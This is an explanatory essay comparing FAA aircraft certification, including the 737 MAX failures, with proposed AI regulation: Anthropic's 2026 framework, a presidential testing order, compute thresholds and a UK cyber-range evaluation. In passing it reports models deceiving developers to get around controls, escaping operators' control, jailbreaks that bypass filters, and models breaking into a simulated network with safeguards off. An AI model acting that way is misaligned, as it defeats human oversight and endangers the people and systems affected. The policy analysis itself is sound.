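Before a new American airliner can carry passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve its design. The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its production system and another for each finished aircraft. These requirements make aviation the stricter of Amodei's two examples, and in June 2026 he used it as his model for AI rules.

### From the design to the fleet

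A manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, the official approval of a design. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the agency and the company then settle which rules the aircraft must meet, most of which come from existing regulations. If the design has a feature that the regulations do not cover, the FAA can write special conditions for it or accept another measure that gives the same level of safety.

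For each rule, the company then proposes a way to show that its design complies, such as a flight test, a calculation or a simulation. The FAA decides whether this evidence would be good enough before the company produces it. Later, FAA staff inspect prototypes, check the engineering data and oversee flight tests. Finally, the company certifies that the design meets the agreed rules, much as an American carmaker does, but the FAA must verify this before it issues the type certificate.

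The production certificate covers manufacturing. Before granting one, the FAA audits the company's quality system, including its control of suppliers, because a safe design is of little use if the factory can't reproduce it. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the holder can then obtain an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft "without further showing". This means the holder doesn't have to prove the design again, but each aircraft still has to be inspected.

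Once an aircraft is in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, an order to inspect, repair or change every aircraft of that type. In an emergency it can ground the whole fleet. These powers are stronger than a car recall, because a driver can usually ignore a recall notice, but an airline may not fly an aircraft that doesn't comply with a directive.

According to the FAA, certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years, and certifying a modified version of an approved aircraft typically takes three to five. Costs are harder to establish, but doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Type certificate* gives rough figures of $1 million for the simplest small aircraft, $25 million for a general aviation aircraft such as a private plane, and hundreds of millions for an airliner.

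### The one-in-a-billion target

The FAA requires manufacturers to consider what could go wrong with an airliner's systems and how bad the result would be. The worse the result, the less likely it must be. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance on this rule, attaches approximate numbers:

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
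|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The regulation sets the limit in words, requiring that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to happen even once over the entire service life of all aircraft of that type. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. Engineers therefore have to assume that any one part can break on any flight, and design the aircraft to survive it.

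The number comes from Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faulty systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They concluded that systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Checking the total for every possible hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

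1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The target is partly a convention, since nobody had counted the hundred failures. The FAA treats it as an aid to judgment and doesn't consider it a forecast of the accident rate. A manufacturer that calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of a failure has not complied if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### Why testing can't prove it

Suppose a manufacturer wanted to prove the target by flying. If a catastrophic failure happens at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of flying T hours without one is:

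P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

With λ at one in a billion and T at 3 billion hours, this is e^(−3), so an aircraft that only just missed the target would have about a 5% chance of flying 3 billion hours without a failure. A manufacturer whose aircraft did so could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below the target. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the general rule that showing a rate below 1 in 10^x per hour takes 3 × 10^x hours without failure for 95% confidence, and 4.6 × 10^x for 99%.

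One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to complete 3 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. If a failure occurred and engineers changed the design, they would have to start counting again.

Even these figures assume that the tests resemble future use exactly and that the testers notice every failure. Ladkin describes a developer who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that the software had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. No amount of testing without a jammer would have revealed this.

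### What fills the gap

Since manufacturers can't measure such a small probability directly, they calculate it from failures that are common enough to measure. For example, an aircraft might have two separate systems for the same job, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can check that rate with about 300,000 hours of testing, or four months with 100 test units. If the failures are independent, the chance that both systems fail during the same one-hour flight is 1 in 100,000 × 100,000, or 1 in 10 billion, which is a tenth of the target.

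Engineers use two kinds of analysis to find the combinations of failures that matter. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they work out what would happen if each component failed. In a fault tree analysis, they start from a disaster, such as a loss of control in flight, and work back to every combination of failures that could lead to it.

The calculation is wrong if one event can disable both systems. A shared power supply might fail, or a burst tire might cut the cables of both. Engineers therefore keep duplicate systems apart and look for causes that could disable both, including mistakes in design and maintenance.

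Software is much harder to treat this way. In the 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argued that no statistical method could show that software was reliable enough for life-critical uses. Unlike a pump, which wears out, software has its faults from the start, and each causes a failure only when a particular input triggers it.

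Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that software have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's requirement. Running one copy of the software until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

They then considered whether developers could predict reliability from their progress in fixing bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, but on only 0.08% after they had removed six. If this trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs. But the last bugs are also the rarest, and finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program. (That this matches the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

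Finally, they argued against relying on redundancy, in which three teams each write a version of the program and the computer follows the majority. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, at least two will fail together about once in 100 million hours. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the rate could be as bad as once in 100 hours. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers seem to find the same problems difficult. To rule out shared failures at the required level, developers would need the same impossibly long tests as before.

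Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers would have to either weaken the requirement or give up on proving by experiment that it was met. Aviation has in effect given up on experimental proof for software. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, published the same year as Butler and Finelli's paper, that the FAA had excluded software faults when it wrote its target. Instead, the FAA relies on what it calls development assurance. Developers write down what the software must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The process is stricter when a malfunction would be more dangerous.

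A careful process makes mistakes less likely, but it doesn't show how many remain. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) looked back after twenty years and found that the basic limits still held. Faster computers let engineers simulate far more hours of operation, but the engineers then had to trust the simulator and the program that judged the results. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that the industry had collected little evidence on which practices made software safer.

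The best evidence that the whole approach works is the accident record. The FAA has kept the numbers from the Concorde program because it believes decades of service have shown that aircraft designed this way are acceptably safe. Regulators had to learn this over time, by investigating crashes and changing the rules.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX went through this entire process, and two of the planes later crashed. Boeing applied for certification in January 2012 and received it in March 2017. Because the MAX was a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, the FAA amended the existing type certificate instead of issuing a new one.

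The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which could make it less stable in some situations. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used readings from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

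The ban on single failures should have stopped this design, but it applies only to failures that the manufacturer classifies as catastrophic. Boeing had put an MCAS malfunction in less serious categories because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. Most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

On 29 October 2018, a MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive but let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff in very similar circumstances, killing another 157 people and bringing the total to 346. The FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months, according to Shepardson (2021).

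Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work on the MAX. US law lets the FAA delegate tasks to qualified people at a manufacturer under the Organization Designation Authorization program. These employees act for the FAA while the company pays their salaries. The FAA has delegated work since the 1920s, and Congress has repeatedly told it to delegate more. The agency insists that this has never been self-certification, since it supervises the work and stays directly involved in testing new technology. It also has good practical reasons to delegate, as its certification service has just over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists for nearly all civil aircraft in the country.

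Two investigations found that this supervision had failed. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the program did not give Boeing's delegated employees enough independence.

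The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) was harsher. It blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, so the wording is partly political. But the inspector general's findings point to similar problems, and, as the committee observed, a "compliant airplane" had crashed twice in less than five months.

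In April 2020, the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* said that the MAX had received an amended certificate because it involved "minor changes" to the previous model. By July 2025, the same passage called them "major changes".

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Under the act, the FAA has told manufacturers to document clearly how a system can fail and how quickly pilots would have to respond, the points Boeing got wrong with MCAS. The act also required a panel of 24 experts to examine Boeing's safety culture, and in February 2024 the panel made 53 recommendations to Boeing and the FAA. In a separate 2022 policy, the FAA ordered companies to investigate and report any interference with delegated employees, and guaranteed those employees direct access to FAA officials.

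Some of the reforms have taken much longer. The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the office's website still lists two as open. One is to update the rule on how thoroughly the FAA must examine a changed version of an approved aircraft.

Manufacturers will probably always take part in certifying their products, because the people who design a new aircraft usually understand it best. This becomes dangerous when the authority no longer understands the product well enough to know what to question. With MCAS, the FAA relied on Boeing's assessments without fully understanding them, so it would have had difficulty noticing that they rested on a bad assumption about pilots. Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would help employees who certify on the authority's behalf speak up, but the authority needs its own experts to judge what they report.

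### Inspectors and a limit on production

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Approving the design could not have prevented the accident, because the design was sound but the aircraft had left the factory without the bolts that should have held the panel in place.

The FAA sent more inspectors into the factories of Boeing and its main supplier, and limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month. Boeing could keep selling the approved aircraft, but could not raise production until it showed that its quality had improved. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 and to 47 in May 2026. Catchpole and Shepardson (2026) reported in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* that Boeing was already studying further increases by July.

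Boeing then had trouble using the full allowance. In September its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said slow wing production was delaying a steady rate of 47 a month, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* reported that the company still hoped to reach 52 a month in 2027. In November, Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that a new assembly line for the aircraft still had to pass an FAA audit before it could start deliveries.

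The FAA did not end delegation after either scandal. It took over issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft from Boeing in 2019, and for the company's larger 787 in 2022. Walsh (2026) reported in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* that the agency returned this authority to Boeing in July 2026 after an eight-month safety review.

The limit on production is unusual because it restrains a company's growth without banning its product. Proposals to limit the pace of AI development, which Amodei and members of Congress took up in November 2026, have a similar purpose.

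### What "like airplanes" would mean for AI

Under a system like the FAA's, an AI developer would go to the authority while planning or training a model. The two would agree on which dangers to examine and what evidence would be convincing. The authority would oversee the tests, and the developer could not release the model until the authority approved it.

The developer might also need the equivalent of a production certificate. Copies of a model are identical, so inspecting each one would be of little use. But an authority could audit how the developer trains its models, protects them from theft and watches for misuse. After release, the authority could order the developer to fix the model or take it out of service, though the order would not affect downloaded copies.

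The biggest difference from American car regulation is that an aircraft manufacturer has to wait when nobody is sure its product is safe, while a carmaker may sell anyway. European type approval also makes carmakers wait, but it mostly checks a vehicle against fixed requirements. The FAA also asks for an analysis of how the particular design could fail, and it can write special conditions for new features. This approach would suit AI, because a new model may have abilities that no existing standard covers.

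An AI authority could not copy the FAA's timetable. Amodei expected competitors to match Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, so a model that spent five years in certification, or even the three that a modified aircraft needs, would be obsolete before its release. But the Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of examining a new version of an approved product too lightly.

The FAA's evidence would be even harder to reproduce for AI. Aircraft engineers can calculate tiny probabilities of failure because they know what each part does, how often it fails and which other parts can take over. Nobody can yet analyze a frontier model this way. Using a second model to check the first might help, but Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to doubt that the two would make different mistakes, especially if they learned from similar data.

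The FAA's guidance on system failures tells engineers to plan for outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, but explicitly excludes sabotage, which other rules cover. With AI, deliberate misuse is one of the main concerns. A developer could protect a model with several safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, and estimate how often each one fails. But it couldn't simply multiply the probabilities as if the failures were independent, because an attacker would look for a request that gets past all of them.

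An AI authority would therefore have to approve models on weaker evidence than the FAA has for aircraft, and without decades of accident records to show whether its methods worked. It could still refuse a model that had failed a test or whose developer could not explain its safeguards. The authority's certificate would mean that experts had looked for serious dangers and found none they considered unacceptable, which is a much weaker assurance than the one-in-a-billion standard implies.

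## Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for testing and blocking AI models

On 10 June 2026, eight weeks after the Financial Times interview, Amodei published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic published an accompanying detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework. Amodei writes in the essay that frontier models should go through technical testing and auditing, as airplanes do, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that falls short of high safety standards. Anthropic (2026) describes how this could work in the framework, which is more cautious than the essay and would let a developer release a model before any outsider had judged it.

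### Who and what the rules would cover

The rules would apply to developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, the same compute threshold as in the EU's AI Act. A developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

A company can now train a model past the compute threshold of 10^25 operations for far less than $1 billion. Suppose it rents AI chips for $2 an hour, and each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Training would take 10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds of chip time, or about 7 million hours, and cost about $14 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. The financial condition would therefore often determine which developers the rules cover. It spares universities and startups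 the cost of complying, but it also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous model. Anthropic does not explain whether a company that adapts someone else's large model counts as having developed it.

Developers would have to test for four dangers:

- biological weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct
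- automated research and development that could make the other three worse

The last category includes recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI helps build a better one without human involvement. The list does not include fraud or discrimination. Anthropic chose these four categories because they could cause severe, hard-to-reverse harm in the near future.

Each developer would publish a safety policy explaining how it assesses these dangers, and certify every year that it had followed the policy. Whenever it released a model that was more capable or had weaker safeguards than its earlier ones, it would publish a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and test results. Every six months it would publish a risk report covering all its models. It could black out trade secrets and dangerous details, but readers should still be able to follow most of the reasoning.

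### Who would test the models

In the essay, Amodei calls for a qualified third party to test every model above the threshold. Under the framework, developers instead test their own models, and an outside evaluator then gives a second opinion. Anthropic says this is because independent evaluation is still immature.

Developers would have to hire an evaluator starting six months after the law passed. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer about the level of risk. It would have to protect confidential information, but the developer generally could not stop it from publishing criticism.

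The proposal would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer. This would almost certainly rule out the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum, which Amodei gave as an example in April. It would also rule out the kind of delegation the FAA allowed at Boeing.

The developer would still choose its evaluator and might look for a lenient one, a problem that EU car law also had to address. Anthropic suggests that the agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund. If legislators left out these suggestions, an evaluator that wanted repeat business would have a reason to go easy on its clients.

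A government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself. In the essay, Amodei is equally open to an agency like the FAA and to regulatory markets, in which the government authorizes and inspects private evaluators.

### Who could block a release

Anthropic firmly recommends the tests and reports, but it presents the power to block a model as a range of options for legislators, who could start with something milder. Under the option it describes, an agency would read the developer's documents and the evaluator's review, and could act in four situations:

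- the developer had not published the required documents or had an evaluation done
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access
- the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that the models still posed a significant risk of catastrophe, even with their safeguards

The agency could fine the developer or bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use, much as NHTSA can order car recalls.

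Amodei wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and Anthropic suggests several safeguards. The agency might have to sue and let a judge decide, with faster or temporary orders in an emergency. It might have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal through a quick court procedure. It might also be allowed to act only in the four situations above, not on its own opinion of a model's risk.

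That last safeguard could be a serious weakness. If the developer and the evaluator both missed a danger, the agency could not act on it even if its own experts had noticed it. The law would make the agency depend on other people's assessments, much as the FAA in practice depended too heavily on Boeing's assessments of MCAS. However, Anthropic lets legislators choose which safeguards to adopt, and court approval alone would prevent many abuses.

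The framework also sets no numerical threshold for a "significant" risk like the head injury score of 700 for cars or the one-in-a-billion target for aircraft, so two competent evaluators could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a model should stay on the market.

### Security and incident reports

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic therefore wants developers to protect the weights and the computers used for training from outsiders and their own staff. It also wants them to hire people to try to break in. Developers would describe their security in general terms to the public and in detail to the agency. Evaluators with access to dangerous versions of a model would also need strong security.

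Developers would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of discovering it. Reportable incidents include the theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights, harm from one of the catastrophic risks, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Developers would also have to report a model that deceived them to get around their controls, if the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and showed that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

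These definitions are narrower than Amodei's summary in the essay, where he asks for prompt reports of safety incidents in all four areas. If a model escaped its operators' control and broke into another company's computers, but injured nobody and did little damage, the developer might not have to report it. Such an incident would still be a useful warning, like the nonfatal failures from which aviation regulators learned a great deal.

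Companies that skipped evaluations or failed to report incidents would face fines that rose with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue, though Anthropic does not propose a percentage. Employees who reported problems in good faith would be legally protected from retaliation.

### An imagined model

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual AI revenue trains a model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations by multiplying these two numbers together and then by six:

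6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25

The model is above the threshold, so the company must guard the weights and test for the four dangers. The tests show that the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The company adds a filter that blocks such requests, concludes in the system card that the remaining risk is low, and releases the model the same day.

Two months later, the evaluator examines the model in its regular review. Its testers get past the filter in an afternoon and publish a finding that the risk is significant. The finding gives the agency grounds to sue. Because a catastrophe could be imminent, the judge temporarily restricts access to the model while the case goes on. The company had planned to release a stronger model with the same filter the following month. The judge forbids that release until the company has fixed the problem.

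Only the stronger model stays off the market from the start, as an uncertified airliner would. The public could use the first model for two months. The evaluator might have examined it sooner, but the framework does not require a company to wait for the result. Legislators who wanted the system Amodei's essay describes would have to add that requirement.

The second half of Anthropic's framework partly addresses models that US law can't reach, by proposing ways to make society harder to attack, whoever builds the AI. It recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling respirators for essential workers. It also recommends that the national cybersecurity agency handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as it does now, in less than seven days each. Slow repairs in Project Glasswing showed the need for this.

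### Why Amodei moved beyond transparency laws

Amodei's main explanation, that the dangers were too unclear before Mythos Preview, fits poorly with his earlier calls for mandatory tests. His argument about how legislators should write the rules is more convincing. He writes that regulators often know too little about a technology to make good decisions, and that its effects may become clear only once it is hard to control, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

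Amodei gives an example from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. He writes that if the company sets itself a rigid list of requirements for future models, the least important ones can easily take up 95% of the work, while some of the biggest dangers turn out to be missing from the list. A law is much harder to change than a company's own policy.

The framework reflects this experience, since it names four dangers without prescribing particular tests or a passing score. In that respect it is looser than Amodei's 2023 proposal to the Senate, which would have required each model to meet a standard before release.

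On enforcement, Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 it objected to "pre-harm enforcement" in California's SB 1047. Under the 2026 framework, an agency could stop a company from releasing models before any harm had occurred, because the company's evaluator was unqualified. Amodei writes in a footnote that he had "mixed feelings" about the California bill, but he does not acknowledge that Anthropic now wants governments to have a kind of power it had asked California to give up. Mythos Preview is a good reason to change one's mind, but it would have been more candid of Amodei to say that he had changed his.

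### Nuclear materials and new drugs

Amodei expects the comparison with airplanes to become outdated, perhaps soon. He writes that the most powerful AI systems could one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and threaten humanity as a whole. Governments might then need much stronger measures than he proposes. His example is biological weapons, where attackers have a large advantage over defenders and a single successful attack could be far worse than a cyberattack.

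He doesn't specify the stronger measures, but nuclear and aviation regulation have different aims. Aviation authorities try to make a product safe enough for ordinary people to use, while governments mostly try to control who has nuclear material at all. Anthropic had already limited access in a similar way, on a small scale, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations.

Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to write such rules now, and prefers laws for today's dangers that governments can quickly strengthen. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint elsewhere in the essay that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. If the nuclear comparison could apply "relatively soon", a legislature that waits for proof may act too late. By November he was asking for more himself, setting out further principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier,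 Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

In the same essay, Amodei asks for lighter drug regulation, although it is one of his three examples of how to regulate AI. He expects AI to produce many more drug candidates, including better and safer ones. A candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation in the United States and Europe, partly because regulators assume that it probably won't work and may be dangerous. He fears that the new candidates would overwhelm regulators and that patients would wait years for good treatments.

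He therefore wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of slower experiments. For example, AI might predict whether a drug is toxic, which would reduce the need to test it on several animal species. It might also simulate a trial's untreated comparison group, so that the trial needs fewer volunteers. He adds that he does not want "snake-oil drugs" or widespread safety problems.

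It makes sense to relax drug rules while tightening AI rules, because regulators have decades of experience with drugs and almost none with frontier models. But Amodei's case for faster drug approval depends on his forecast that AI-designed drugs will be unusually good. Drug regulators are skeptical because so many promising candidates have failed. They would be right to wait until AI predictions had proved accurate in real trials before speeding up approval, and Amodei sets the same condition for the new methods.

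### Whether 10^25 operations is the right threshold

Anthropic provided some of the best evidence on the threshold on 4 December 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The models under that figure included some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

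California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute, and most of the company's 2026 models fell below it. Outsiders could not easily have known this, because AI companies usually keep such figures secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a rule based only on 10^26 could miss highly capable models. He thought it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the regulations, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Pho (2026) had reported in September, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considered it a mistake that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI.

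Anthropic's lower threshold is therefore an improvement, but it may not last. Kaplan wrote that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations, so some of them could be close to 10^25 or even below it. The word "most" also leaves room for the strongest models to have used more than 10^26, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a discussion under backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that with techniques discovered since then a developer could match it with a third as many, or 10^26. If developers made the same saving every year, the number of operations needed after t years would be:

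10^26 / 3^t

This falls below 10^25 after about 2.1 years, though the starting figure is a guess and progress could be slower.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the threshold is too low. In October, he wrote that a bill circulating in Congress, which he said Anthropic had written, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, he added that leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold. He argued that rich companies could easily afford to comply but smaller competitors would struggle, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

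Sacks is right that many models will cross the threshold; *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. But Kaplan's disclosure four days after Sacks's objection undermined the claim that the threshold is a hundred times too low, since some record-setting models had used less than ten times as many operations as the threshold. The objection about small companies also has little force against the June framework, whose financial condition exempts them, though it would be much stronger against a bill without that condition. Anthropic would adjust the condition's $500 million figure only for inflation, and the industry is growing much faster than that, so more companies will earn enough from AI to reach it over time.

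McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. A threshold of 10^26 would cover a less efficient competitor's model but miss an equally capable Claude model. Anthropic is asking for a rule that would cover more of its own products, although this is little evidence of which companies could best afford to comply.

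Anthropic accepts in the framework that a threshold based on a model's abilities may eventually make more sense than one based on computation. Measurements taken during training can mislead. According to Kaplan's figures, as reported by Radar Digital, three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. The difference came from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. A law could use computation as an early warning and abilities as the final criterion.

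### President Trump's voluntary testing order

Eight days before Anthropic published the framework, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that selects models by their abilities. The order told federal agencies to develop a secret set of tests for how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

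| | Anthropic's framework | Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory for large developers | Voluntary |
| Models | More than 10^25 operations | Above a secret level of cyberattack ability |
| Dangers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | Cyberattacks |
| Testing | Developer, then an independent evaluator | Federal agencies |
| Timing | At release, with a risk report every six months | Before release |
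| Power to block a model | Yes, in the options offered to legislators | No |

The order is much weaker overall, but it is better in that it focuses directly on what a model can do and lets the government examine a model before its public release. But a developer that expected a bad result could choose not to take part.

The order was deliberately weak. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs, but the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the government's review. PBS reported that Trump refused to sign a version on 21 May, telling reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China and other countries. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also said that it was not overseeing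 AI models, because oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), nevertheless called the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Amodei welcomed the order in his essay as an incremental step toward a larger role for government.

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration compelled Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released that week. The government was worried about an alleged way to "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, saying it had no other way to comply. The company disagreed with the decision in a blog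 post, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*.

Two days after Anthropic proposed that governments should be able to block models, the US government effectively blocked two of Anthropic's. It must have used other powers, since the voluntary scheme was not due for another seven weeks. Under the strictest version of Anthropic's safeguards, officials would have needed a published finding of significant risk and a judge's approval. The episode supports Amodei's demand for limits on the power to block models. But a working jailbreak is dangerous, and waiting for an evaluator's review could have left the models open to misuse for weeks, unless a court had issued an emergency order.

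The details of the voluntary scheme were still uncertain on 3 August, when SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that the scheme might also specify which businesses could use frontier models before a review.

### How people received the proposal

News reports focused on the power to block models. Quartz (2026) described the framework as a call for Congress to require independent tests and let the government block or delay dangerous releases. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* called it the more aggressive of two policy papers Anthropic published together, the other being about jobs and the economy. These reports describe Anthropic's eventual goal accurately, but they make the proposal sound more settled than it is, since the company left open what form the blocking power would take.

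European readers already had the AI Act, so the main new element for them would be an order barring a company from releasing its next model until it had corrected a violation.

In Latin America, after CNN Chile's report, Radar Digital covered Kaplan's training figures in December. The outlet, which publishes in Portuguese, Spanish and English, did not examine what Anthropic's position would mean for countries that use frontier models but do not build them. Amodei's answer is a coalition of democracies with compatible rules, so that a company could follow similar standards in each country and regulators could learn from one another.

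Like Anthropic's proposal, a draft bill released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included mandatory independent audits of frontier developers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The draft would also have overridden local laws on AI development while preserving those on how people use AI. Anthropic's framework would let Congress override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only on the specific matters those rules cover. Until then, states would keep their full power to regulate AI.

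## What tests of AI models could show in 2026

By the end of 2026, evaluators could measure well some of the dangerous things an AI model could do if it were misused or out of control. They knew much less about whether its safeguards would prevent them, and companies and governments had not agreed on how much of the remaining risk was acceptable. These are separate problems for AI, whereas a single crash test covers the danger to people in a car, the protection against it and the amount of harm the law will tolerate.

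### Breaking into a simulated network

The clearest results came from cybersecurity. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest "cyber range", a simulated computer network that a model has to break into by itself. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

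The institute had deliberately left a weak spot in its earlier ranges. Zero Energy has stronger defenses and no planted way in, as the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, so a model has to find a route that the designers did not intend. The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
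|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
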